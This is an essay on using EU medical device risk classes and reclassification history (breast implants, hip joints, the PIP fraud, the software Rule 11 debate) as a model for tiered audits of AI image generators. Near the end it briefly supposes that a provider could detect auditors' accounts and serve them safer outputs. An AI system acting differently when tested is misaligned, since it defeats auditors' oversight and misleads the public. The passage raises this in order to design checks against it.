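# EU medical device classes as a model for tiering audits of image generators by deployment setting

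## The EU device classes, the inspections attached to them, and how image generators are supplied

Medical devices are products with a medical purpose that work mainly by physical means rather than through the chemical or metabolic action of a drug. They include sticking plasters, spectacles, pacemakers and software. EU law places each device in one of four risk classes, and the class determines how closely an independent inspection body examines the device and its manufacturer. No public authority approves a device before it goes on sale.

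Image generators are AI systems that make or alter pictures from text, other pictures, or both. Auditors test, for example, how often a generator produces sexual images of real people, or whether it draws doctors as men and nurses as women. The same generator may serve a radiology researcher, a newspaper's picture desk and a teenager with a chatbot, and these uses may not all call for the same audit. Could the strictness of an audit depend on the deployment setting (where the generator is used, by whom and for what purpose), much as the inspection of a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states?

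Medical device law is a natural place to look for a model because it covers very different products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the device rules, cites a World Health Organization estimate that there are two million kinds of device on the world market, in more than 7,000 generic groups. If all of them faced the same inspections, the rules would either ruin bandage makers or do little to protect people with heart implants.

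### The four classes

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, or MDR, took effect in May 2021. It divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The Commission labels these classes low, low to medium, medium to high, and high risk.

A sticking plaster is in class I because it only covers broken skin and soaks up fluid. A dental filling is in class IIa because it stays in the body for years, but in a tooth, where a failure is seldom dangerous. Condoms are in class IIb, and if one fails, the result can be pregnancy or infection. The automated defibrillator in a railway station is in class III because it largely decides the treatment from its own reading of the patient's heart rhythm. The pattern was the same under the directives that preceded the MDR, for which the European Commission (2012) listed corrective glasses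 in class I, tracheal tubes in IIa, X-ray machines in IIb and heart valves in III.

EU classification rules start from the vulnerability of the human body, according to *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which includes representatives of the member states. The rules use criteria that anyone can check against a product description: how long the device touches the body, how far it enters, which part it affects, whether the effect is local or spreads, and whether it needs a source of energy. Nobody has to calculate a probability of harm to assign a class. Van Garsse (2026) reports in *MDCG Updates Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* that the guidance was revised in April 2026 with new definitions and examples.

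No single criterion determines a device's class. The European Commission's *Medical device classification* page describes class IIa devices as those that remain in the body for between 60 minutes and 30 days. This is a reasonable approximation, but it is wrong for dental fillings, which are class IIa and stay in the body for much longer.

A common objection to risk tiers for AI is that some AI technologies do not pose "risks" in the strict sense, since nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) makes this argument, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black. It is a good objection to any scheme that claims to measure risk, but it has less force against the device classes, which rely on visible features and need only a dependable link between a feature and a kind of harm. For example, a device that touches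 the heart can kill, whatever its exact failure rate. It is difficult to find features of image generators that are linked to harm as dependably, and there is no long clinical record to draw them from.

Fry also complains that any definition of risk reflects whose interests the regulator considers, and this complaint carries over more readily to image generators. The device classes depend mostly on harm to the patient's body. The people harmed by an image generator are often those shown in its images rather than its users or customers.

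### What each class triggers

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. Many of those requirements are the same in every class, and higher classes mainly add more outside checking. All devices must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, and all manufacturers must report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health.

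Class I devices ordinarily need no inspection by an outside body. The manufacturer draws up a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and may then sell the device. An outside body is involved only if the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument, and it checks only the sterility, measurement or reuse.

From class IIa upward, the manufacturer must engage a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The Commission counted 51 under the MDR in December 2025. The manufacturer chooses which one to apply to, which creates an evident conflict of interest that several provisions are meant to limit. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once and must disclose any earlier refusal. The notified body's staff who make the final decision must not be those who carried out the assessment.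 A lead auditor should not normally handle the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.

A notified body examines the company and the product separately. It audits the company's quality management system, meaning the procedures for design, purchasing, production, complaints and corrections, and visits the premises. It reviews the product's technical file, including the clinical evidence, and may require further tests. Manufacturers of class IIa, IIb and III devices all undergo the company audit. The classes differ mainly in how many technical files the notified body reviews.

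The table shows the standard route under Articles 52, 85 and 86 and Annex IX. Manufacturers of devices above class I may choose certain alternatives, such as having the notified body test a specimen of the product type.

| Class | Before sale | Notified body's checks after sale | Manufacturer's safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technical file and self-declaration; no notified body, except for sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices | None in the ordinary case | Surveillance report, with updates when necessary; authorities may request it |
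| IIa | Audit of the quality system; assessment of at least one representative file per category of devices | Audit at least every 12 months; unannounced visit at least once every five years; further sample files | Periodic safety update report, with an update at least every two years |
| IIb | Audit of the quality system; assessment of at least one representative file per generic device group; for implants, every file unless the type is on an exempt list | As for IIa | Periodic safety update report, with an update at least every year |
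| III | Audit of the quality system; assessment of every file | Audits and unannounced visits as for IIa; tests of parts or materials essential to the device's integrity | As for IIb; the notified body also reviews each report |

Class IIb files are sampled by generic device group, which is narrower than the category used for class IIa, so a company with the same catalogue will have more files reviewed in class IIb. In both classes, the notified body's sampling plan must cover every device on a certificate before the certificate expires, and no certificate lasts longer than five years without reassessment.

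Unannounced visits, unlike scheduled ones, are meant to check the devices that customers receive, not just the specimen that the manufacturer prepared for approval. The notified body keeps its plan for these visits secret. On the day, it tests devices from the production line, or buys them on the market, to see whether they match the technical file. If they do not, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

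Manufacturers of class III devices, and of implants generally, must also run a clinical investigation before sale, with some exceptions. For class III implants, and for certain class IIb devices that deliver medicines, the notified body must also send its clinical assessment to an expert panel through the Commission. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion and 60 days to deliver one. A notified body that departs from the panel's advice must publicly justify doing so.

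These duties can be relaxed. The 2017 text exempted some class IIb implants from file-by-file assessment, including sutures, staples, tooth crowns and bone screws. According to Abreu Advogados' *New European Commission Delegated Regulations on Medical Devices* (2026), a Commission act in force since 19 July 2026 lengthened that list, and a companion act lengthened the list of devices exempt from clinical investigations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.3.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2026) bases the relief on well-established technology, meaning simple devices with stable designs, known safety characteristics and a long history on the market. Such relief would be hard to justify for most image generators, because their providers may replace the underlying model within months.

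A tiered system can rank products sensibly and still require too heavy an inspection at one tier. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission reported that the new device rules had strengthened safety and transparency, but at high and often disproportionate cost, and warned that small firms especially might stop supplying devices. Another complaint is that certification is unpredictable. RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* describes new certification timelines, with rules on when they may be paused, which will apply from 25 February 2027.

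### How a device gets its class

Manufacturers classify their own products, according to *Qualification and classification of medical devices*, from the Irish regulator, the HPRA. If the notified body disagrees, the authority of the member state where the manufacturer has its registered office decides. The Commission can settle the class of a whole product group. It can also override the ordinary rules and reclassify a group on public-health grounds when new scientific evidence or reports from the market call for it.

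Annex VIII of the MDR contains 22 classification rules, preceded by a short set of implementing rules on how to apply them. The foundation is implementing rule 3.1, under which a device's intended purpose governs its classification. *Intended purpose and classification*, from the Finnish regulator Fimea, gives the legal definition of intended purpose as the use for which the manufacturer intends the device, according to its label, instructions, promotional or sales material and clinical evaluation. A claim in a brochure can therefore raise a product's class, but a use that customers invent does not affect it.

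As a result, identical objects can fall into different classes. Under Rule 5, for example, a soft tube that stays in the body for a few days and connects to no powered equipment is in class I if the manufacturer sells it for the nose, but in class IIa if it is sold for the urinary tract.

Sometimes the rules come close to naming a setting. Under Rule 10, powered devices for direct diagnosis are generally in class IIa, but they move to IIb if the manufacturer intends them for clinical situations where the patient is in immediate danger. For laboratory and home tests, which are covered by a separate regulation (the IVDR), Fimea notes that the risk classification takes account of the intended users and their expertise, so a test for lay people may be classed differently from one for laboratory staff. These rules are the best support in device law for tying audits of image generators to deployment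 setting, but the support is limited because the setting is determined by the manufacturer's statement rather than by an inspector's observation of who uses the product and where.

The MDR holds manufacturers to what they state. The manufacturer of a device above class I must submit its plan to the notified body before changing the device's intended use or the claims it makes about the device. The full rules for clinical investigations apply to studies of a certified device outside its stated purpose, as they do for a device without a certificate. The notified body can also narrow the purpose, for instance to certain groups of patients. A certificate is therefore evidence about one use, and the manufacturer cannot simply apply it to another.

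Under Rule 3.3, software that drives a device or influences its use takes the class of that device, so the control program of a class IIb infusion pump is also in class IIb. Software that is independent of any other device is classified separately under Rule 11, which the Commission has proposed to rewrite.

Under Rule 3.4, if a device is not meant solely or mainly for one part of the body, the manufacturer must classify it by its most critical specified use. If the maker of the soft tube sells it for both the nose and the urinary tract, every tube is in class IIa, including those used only in the nose.

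Under Rule 3.5, if several rules apply to the same device, the one that gives the highest class prevails. For example, a defibrillator delivers energy to the body in a potentially hazardous way, which would put it in class IIb under Rule 9. But it also has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, so Rule 22 puts it in class III.

Each of these rules has an obvious counterpart for image generators. A filter or control program could take the tier of the tool it serves, and a generator sold to both hospitals and hobbyists could take the hospital tier. Rule 3.4 is harder to apply because it depends on the uses that the manufacturer has "specified" in writing, and the provider of a general image generator may offer a text box without listing any uses. If a missing list counts as no critical use, the generator falls in the lowest tier whatever people do with it, but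 if it counts as every use, all general generators fall in the highest tier and the tiers no longer distinguish between them.

### From the model to the published picture

A medical device usually has one manufacturer, who is responsible for the design, production and label. The notified body issues its certificate only to that manufacturer, but it can also audit a supplier whose work strongly affects the finished device. An image generator reaches the public through a supply chain with four links, which different parties often control.

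The supply chain starts with the base model, the trained network on which many applications and modified versions are built. Its developer typically gathers a very large collection of pictures with descriptions and trains the network until it can produce a new picture to match a new description. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. The developer controls the training data and the training, and chooses whether to keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. After publication, anyone can copy, run and retrain the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

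The system is the model together with the software that makes it usable. It may include a filter that checks requests, another that checks pictures before the user sees them, and a tool that marks pictures as artificial. The EU's AI Act calls the party that puts such a system on the market its provider. A provider that runs the system on its own servers can change the filters quickly. If it supplies the software for others to run, they can usually switch the filters off.

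The application comes next. It might be a research tool in a hospital, an illustration service for a newsroom or a button in a chat app. Its operator controls who may log in, what instructions users receive and what happens to the pictures. Under the AI Act, a party that uses an AI system professionally is a deployer. A company that builds an application on someone else's model may itself be a provider.

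The supply chain ends with the published picture. The person who posts it controls the first publication, and the platform can label it or take it down. Control is limited after that, because anyone who has seen the picture can copy it without the caption, and the model's developer and the application's operator may not know.

One company may hold all four links if it trains a model, builds it into its own chatbot and owns the social network where users post the results. At the other extreme, a student may download free weights, retrain them at home and post the results through an anonymous account. Auditors following a procedure designed for the company would have hardly anyone to audit in the student's case.

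Safeguards are spread along the chain in the same way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a ban on sexual deepfakes, lists possible measures in its preamble. Data cleaning and refusal training happen while the model is being made. Prompt guardrails and output filters are part of the system. Usage restrictions and abuse detection fall mostly to whoever runs the application, and notice-and-action procedures begin once someone complains. If an auditor tests only the hosted system and finds that it blocks nearly every harmful request, that result applies to the model and filters together. It does not show what the same weights will produce on a private computer with the filters removed.

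The deployment setting can be seen only at the application level. The operator of the hospital tool knows who uses it and what they do with the pictures, but may have no access to the training data or the weights. The developer has that access but may never learn that the hospital uses its model. Under device law, the same company states the device's purpose and holds the technical file, so the notified body can compare the two in one visit. For an image generator, an auditor may have to gather this information from companies in different countries that have no contract with each other.

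The AI Act contains a partial remedy. If a company changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes over the duties of the provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must give that company sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a provider that does not want to share its records may need only a sentence in its terms of use.

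Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who owns each part of its supply chain. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office also supervises systems built on such models when one corporate group makes both, with exceptions for some sectors. The Commission has similar powers over AI systems inside very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. A hospital tool from an independent company and a chatbot from the model's developer can therefore have different supervisors even if they use the same base model.

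### Where the AI Act places image generators

The AI Act also sorts AI systems into tiers, largely by their intended purpose. Fry describes four categories, from most to least restricted. The first is prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The second is high-risk systems, whose duties include risk management and a conformity assessment before sale. The third is limited-risk systems, which have transparency duties, and the fourth is minimal-risk systems, for which the Act has few requirements. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, regardless of how the models are later used.

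An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. It can also be a product covered by one of the product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

An ordinary image generator meets neither condition, so it is not high-risk unless someone intends it for a listed use, such as part of a tool that assesses job applicants. Under the transparency duties of Article 50, however, providers must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although generators on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Neither duty requires an outside body to inspect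 the generator before release.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, they apply mainly through changes to the product law itself. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission's device proposal of December 2025 would also amend the list. Device class therefore already helps determine whether AI software is high-risk under the Act. AI software in class IIa or above becomes high-risk by this route, while software in class I ordinarily needs no notified body and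 so does not.

For a high-risk device, the notified body will check the requirements of the AI Act and the MDR in a single conformity assessment. From August 2028, a company that sells an image generator to reconstruct hospital scans for diagnosis will face this combined assessment. A company that builds an illustration app on the same base model will have to mark its pictures as AI-generated but will not need an assessment by a notified body.

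## Breast implants and hip joints: raising the class of a product after harm

A device's class depends on features that anyone can check before it goes on sale, but some dangers appear only after surgeons have fitted it in thousands of patients. The European Commission can then override the ordinary rules, as it did when it raised breast implants from class IIb to class III in 2003 and hip, knee and shoulder replacements in 2005. The higher class did not prevent one manufacturer from filling its breast implants with industrial silicone, as the French authorities found in 2010.

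### Breast implants

The demand for stricter rules came from patients. CORDIS's *Halt silicone implants, says Petitions Committee* reports that a self-help group of women who had suffered after implant surgery petitioned the European Parliament for an immediate ban. Parliament then ordered a scientific study. The European Commission's *Community and National Measures in Relation to Breast Implants* (2001) dates the petitions to 1998 and reports that the scientists found no evidence linking silicone gel implants to disease. They did find problems that came mainly from the product's design: silicone seeped through intact shells, scar tissue shrank around the implant, and shells ruptured. Estimates of the rupture rate ranged from 5 to 51 per cent depending on the study, according to CORDIS's *Parliament committee calls for research into breast implants*.

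This was weak evidence for a ban, and neither Parliament nor the Commission chose one. Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for ban on silicon breast implants for those under eighteen* (2001) records that in June 2001 Parliament voted by 422 to 70 for a report that welcomed the Commission's plan for safety measures. That November the Commission announced the move to class III, for the narrow reason that it wanted the notified body to approve each implant's technical file explicitly. It also conceded that technical requirements alone could not protect women sufficiently, and asked member states to improve patient information and consider national implant registers.

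France and the United Kingdom formally requested the change. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) granted the request in two pages and cites no study. The Commission reasoned only that the highest possible level of safety required notified bodies to examine the design dossier, which describes the product and the evidence for it. The new class applied from 1 September 2003. Manufacturers of implants already on sale under the affected procedures had until 1 March 2004 to pass a reassessment.

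### Hip, knee and shoulder joints

The same two countries wrote to the Commission about artificial joints on 5 November 2002. The British regulator was worried about the performance of hip implants, according to FDAnews' *New EC Rule Addresses Hip, Knee and Shoulder Joint Replacements*. The authorities argued that joints did not always work the first time, that replacing a failed one was particularly risky, and that manufacturers had caused problems by making apparently minor changes to joints that had worked well. Notified bodies only spot-checked the design files of class IIb devices.

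The device industry fought this request hard. Its European association, Eucomed, commissioned a legal opinion, Oppenheimer's *Reclassification of Medical Devices* (2003), which argues the industry's side but sets out the dispute in detail. The law required a "duly substantiated" request, but the letter from the British and French authorities was two pages long with no annexes. It included no incident data, even though member states already had a duty to record serious incidents with devices. The lawyers concluded that the Commission could not lawfully propose the change and in any case had to consult scientists first. Even the precautionary principle, which lets EU institutions act before a danger is certain, required a specific, identified risk.

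Eucomed also argued that the evidence linked the failures more to the surgeon's experience, the operating technique and the patient's condition than to faulty design. If that was right, closer review of design files would add cost without preventing many failures. Eucomed also warned that the change would inhibit innovation and that notified bodies could not assess so many products individually.

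The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005) partly answers the objection about causes. Its general test is that reclassification is appropriate where the higher class's procedures will deal better with a particular product's shortcomings. The Commission then listed shortcomings that an examiner could find in a file. Long-term performance data were not always available when a new joint went on sale, and small design changes to trouble-free joints had led to early failures. Hips and knees also bear weight, and surgeons were fitting joints in younger patients, who would need them to last longer. The Commission gave no failure rates, so the directive does not show how much of the problem came from design.

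The industry did win a narrower scope. The original request covered all total joint replacements, but a Commission working party limited the draft to hips, knees and shoulders in the hope of avoiding delay, according to Clinica's *EU regulators to amend total joint reclassification proposal*. Medtech Insight's *Device Type Reclassification Urged As Alternative To EU Implant Proposal* reports that Eucomed, faced with a plan to move implants in general from class IIb to class III, urged member states to reclassify specific product types instead.

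Member states applied the new class to joints from 1 September 2007. Manufacturers with existing certificates had until September 2009 or September 2010, depending on the assessment procedure they had used. The process took almost eight years from the letter to the last deadline. Some manufacturers did not have to do anything because they had used a procedure that was identical for both classes, in which a notified body tested a specimen of the joint and then checked either the finished products or the production system.

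The difference was considerable for the others. BSI's *Reclassification* (2016), a brochure from a notified body, describes what class III requires beyond the review of every file. The certificate must list every variant of the product, and the notified body must approve any change or addition to that list. A manufacturer must also correct any deficiency before approval, not just promise to correct it later. These checks closely match the authorities' complaint about small design changes.

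Reclassification also created a risk for patients who already had a joint. If a manufacturer did not take an older joint through the new assessment, it could no longer sell spare parts for it. The French regulator, ANSM, said that if a surgeon could not get the part to replace one worn component, the patient might face a more traumatic operation to replace the whole joint. ANSM pointed to an exemption under which hospitals could use an uncertified part.

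### The PIP affair

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about 400,000 breast implants worldwide, according to an EU scientific committee's estimate in RTTNews' *European Parliament proposes stricter safety checks on breast implants*. About 40,000 women received them in the United Kingdom, 30,000 in France, 10,000 in Spain and 7,500 in Germany. Investigators looked into PIP because its implants were rupturing unusually soon, and found that it had used industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade material. The implants left the EU market in 2010.

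Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the women in Germany, received her implants in 2008, more than four years after the deadline for bringing breast implants up to class III. She had them removed after the fraud became known. PIP was by then insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP had engaged to audit its quality system. She asked for €40,000 and a declaration that TÜV would be liable for any future financial loss. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) includes her main argument that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by inspecting delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

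Class III had added little that could expose this kind of fraud. In its 2001 instructions, the Commission asked for a detailed chemical description of the filling, tests of the gel, and tests of the shell's strength on finished implants. But the manufacturer did the tests and submitted the results. A notified body could examine a design dossier carefully and approve the silicone described in it while the factory used a different one. To detect the substitution, someone had to analyse an implant from the production line or a clinic, or compare the company's purchases with its output.

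In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that, under the law in force at the time, notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* adds that notified bodies had some discretion in how they worked but had to act with all due diligence.

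The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use devices, and left it to national law to decide when they must pay compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent in certifying PIP and held it liable to some of the women who had sued there. What a notified body has to pay for a poor audit may therefore depend on where the patient sues.

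### Unannounced visits since PIP

The fraud led to demands for surprise inspections. The European Parliament's *Resolution on defective silicone gel breast implants made by French company PIP*, adopted in 2012, urged member states to carry them out at least annually for the highest-risk devices. In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The recommendation was not binding, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reports doubt after the Schmitt ruling about whether notified bodies had to make such visits at all.

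The MDR removed the doubt, but it requires only one unannounced visit every five years. Its rules for class III devices address the PIP case more directly. Notified bodies must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities the manufacturer made or bought match the number of finished devices. A company that bought too little approved silicone for the implants it sold would fail that check unless it also falsified its records.

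The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would relax the rule on visits. Notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", meaning when they have a specific reason for concern. Where no safety issues have arisen, they could carry out scheduled audits every two years instead of every year. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that notified bodies could then direct their scrutiny according to risk, a company's record and signals from the market. The consumer organisation BEUC disagrees, and asks in *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) that surprise visits should not need a cause. Team-NB represents the notified bodies, which earn fees from these audits but also know what the visits turn up. It objects to a "cumulative and systematic reduction of preventive regulatory safeguards", according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns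 about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*.

The PIP case strongly supports BEUC's position. Concern arose there because implants were rupturing inside patients, so a visit made in response would have come after the harm. A for-cause rule would bring unannounced visits closer to Schmitt, where the duty to investigate further began with evidence of a problem. The rule makes more sense for defects that show up early in complaints or returned products.

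The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### How the Commission reclassifies a group today

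Rule 8 of the MDR now puts breast implants and both total and partial joint replacements in class III, so they no longer depend on special directives. Article 51 sets out how other groups of devices can be reclassified on public-health grounds. A member state may request a reclassification or the Commission may start one, and in either case the Commission must consult the MDCG. It then adopts an implementing act, which a committee of member states votes on. The act applies directly, whereas the directives of 2003 and 2005 took effect only after each country had changed its own law. The Commission used this power in 2022 for several products without a medical purpose, including brain stimulators.

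The 2025 proposal would keep this procedure but require the Commission to consider proportionality and how other countries classify the device. It would also let the Commission amend the classification rules themselves without a full legislative process, to reflect technical or scientific progress or international developments. That could make it faster to raise or lower a device's class.

The proposal would add deadlines for disputes about the class of a single product. When a manufacturer and its notified body disagree, the national authority would have 30 days to consult the other member states on a draft decision. If none raised a substantiated disagreement, the authority would decide within 90 days of receiving the case. Otherwise an expert panel would give an opinion within 30 days, and the authority would have another 30 days to decide. A similar consultation would apply when an authority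 believes a device already on sale is in the wrong class. The European Commission also wants authorities to publish the non-confidential parts of the results, which would let other manufacturers see how the rules apply to similar products.

### Moving and enforcing an audit tier

Auditors may also place an image generator in a low tier and then learn that people are using it to do serious harm. An audit scheme therefore needs a way to raise the tier and a rule about how much evidence this takes. If the Commission had insisted on reliable failure rates, joints might have stayed in class IIb for years, because the lack of long-term data was part of the problem. But a regulator that moves products on assertion alone may impose audits that address the wrong cause, as Eucomed feared. The Commission's 2005 test is a good compromise. Whoever asks for a higher tier should identify the shortcoming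 and explain which of the additional checks would catch it.

Reclassifying image generators as slowly as joint replacements would be useless, since a provider may have replaced the model several times before the new tier applied. The definition of the group matters for the same reason. The 2005 directive defined joint replacements by their function, so a manufacturer could not escape the higher class with a new design. If a regulator raised the tier of one named model version, the provider could leave the group with its next release. A definition such as "tools that alter photographs of real people" would still cover that release.

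The AI Act has only a limited mechanism of this kind. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within the fields the annex already covers. If a general image generator caused harm outside those fields, the Commission could not use this power to make it high-risk.

A higher tier also protects people only if the auditors examine what can go wrong. For an image generator, the equivalent of PIP's dossier is the provider's documentation and the version it prepares for testing. Users may get a different version, either because the provider deceived the auditors or because it later changed a filter for ordinary reasons. Auditors can check for both by opening ordinary accounts and repeating their tests on the live service, which is far easier than obtaining implants and analysing the gel. For published weights, they can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that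 of the version they tested. This confirms what the developer released, but the check doesn't cover copies that other people have retrained.

TÜV's defenders could reply that no audit scheme reliably catches deliberate fraud. A company willing to put the wrong silicone into implants would presumably forge an invoice too, and an AI provider could try to recognise the auditors' accounts and give them safer pictures. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to audit only documents, because some checks are much harder to cheat than others. To pass a laboratory test on implants bought from clinics at random, PIP would have had to put approved silicone in nearly all its implants. Such checks also cost honest companies money, so it makes sense to reserve them for the highest tiers. Many failures involve no fraud. The design changes that worried the British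 and French authorities, for example, were the sort that a manufacturer might submit openly for review.

Fraud can get past an audit, so regulators also depend on reports of harm after sale. Ruptures eventually exposed the fraud in PIP's implants, and each patient's doctor could find out who had made her implants. But a woman who appears in a fake sexual image may never see it, and if she does, she may be unable to find out which generator produced it.

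## Medical software: one program, different classes by clinical setting

EU law classifies software that works independently of other devices by what people do with its output and how badly a patient could suffer if that output were wrong. An assessor cannot classify a program by how far it enters the body or how long it stays there, because it never touches the patient. Under the EU rule, a program that assesses photographs of skin lesions may be in one class in a dermatologist's clinic and in another on a patient's phone. This is the closest device law comes to matching inspection to deployment setting. The EU is now rewriting the rule, and much of the argument is about which features of a setting should count.

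### The present Rule 11

Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or an irreversible decline. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

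Very little medical software falls in class I. A program counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and such programs nearly always provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, which puts them in a higher class. One of the rare class I examples in the MDCG's 2019 guidance on software is an app that calculates fertile days for couples who want a child. If the manufacturer sells the same calculation for contraception, Rule 15 puts it in class IIb.

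*Life Sciences and Healthcare*, from the international law firm Osborne Clarke, says that Rule 11's broad wording has often put software in a higher class than people expected. It adds that the EU's own evaluation of the device rules found some "unnecessary up-classification". The step from class I to IIa probably matters most to a small company, because it requires a notified body for the first time and, for AI software, normally triggers the AI Act's high-risk rules.

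### The matrix of 2014

In its guidance, the MDCG interprets Rule 11 using a matrix from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The IMDRF published the matrix in 2014 in a document known as N12.

The assessor first classifies the patient's situation as critical, serious or non-serious. It is critical if accurate and timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or similar harm. It is serious if a correct answer matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions or lasting damage, but there is usually more time. All other situations are non-serious.

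The assessor then considers how the output will be used. Software "treats or diagnoses" if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" care if the output guides the next step, such as by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or detecting early signs of disease. It only "informs" care if it lists options or gathers information that nobody is expected to act on soon.

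Each combination of situation and role belongs to one of four IMDRF categories, which the MDCG has mapped to EU device classes. The category also depends partly on who uses the software. If lay people use it in a serious situation without professional support, the assessor treats the situation as critical.

### The Commission's draft

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11 that uses the matrix's terms. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) quotes the draft in full and criticises it at length. COCIR is the European trade association for the medical imaging, radiotherapy, health IT and electromedical industries.

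The draft makes class I the default. Software moves up if its output is intended for a disease or condition in one of these circumstances:

- class III: a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration;
- class IIb: a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or any use that drives care in a critical situation;
- class IIa: a non-serious situation, a use that drives care in a serious situation, or a use that informs care in a critical or serious one.

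The European Commission expects its changes to move some devices, including software, into lower classes. According to RAPS, the aim is to match software classes more closely to clinical risk.

COCIR doubts that the draft would have this effect. A "non-serious situation" is enough to put software in class IIa, and more serious situations put it in IIa or higher. Under the strictest-rule principle, software that meets several of the descriptions takes the highest resulting class. COCIR concludes that class I would be empty, although the draft presents it as the default. *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, also warns of systematic up-classification under Rule 11.

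COCIR's reading follows the words closely, but if a critical situation is always enough for class III, even software that only informs care in such a situation is in class III. The separate provisions on driving and informing care then never have any effect. Where the Commission lists a situation without saying what the software does, it presumably means software that treats or diagnoses. On that interpretation, seven of the matrix's nine combinations keep their present class. The other two, software that drives or informs care in a non-serious situation, drop from class IIa to class I.

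A court would probably prefer the second interpretation, because judges are reluctant to treat parts of a law as meaningless. Even so, a manufacturer that relied on it would have to sell its product as class I and hope the authorities agreed. Adding the words "to treat or diagnose" in three places would remove most of the doubt.

COCIR also objects to the phrase "risk of causing" because the draft does not make clear whether the risk must come from the software's output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the chain of people who act on the output. Melanoma can kill whether or not a program assesses it, so if the disease's own danger counts, even a trivial melanoma app is in class III. If only the output counts, the assessor has to estimate how likely a wrong answer is to change what happens to the patient.

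### Oversight by a health professional

COCIR wants to stop classifying software by whether its output drives or informs care. It would keep the seriousness of the situation as a criterion and add whether a health professional oversees the software's use. Without oversight, software for critical situations would be in class III and software for serious ones in class IIb. With oversight, both would be in class IIa. Software for non-serious situations would be in class I either way.

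The association argues that authorities can check oversight in practice by finding out whether a qualified professional sees the output before anybody acts on it and can reject or change it. The line between driving and informing care is harder to draw because the IMDRF's definitions overlap. For example, the definition of informing care mentions both gathering information and providing options, but it is unclear whether software must do both. Much software gives a single conclusion and no options, so on a strict reading it drives care.

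According to COCIR, the IMDRF has itself moved in this direction with N81, a 2025 document that puts less weight on the old categories and more on practical control and oversight. COCIR says that the Commission's staff recommended aligning EU law with N81, but that the draft follows the older N12.

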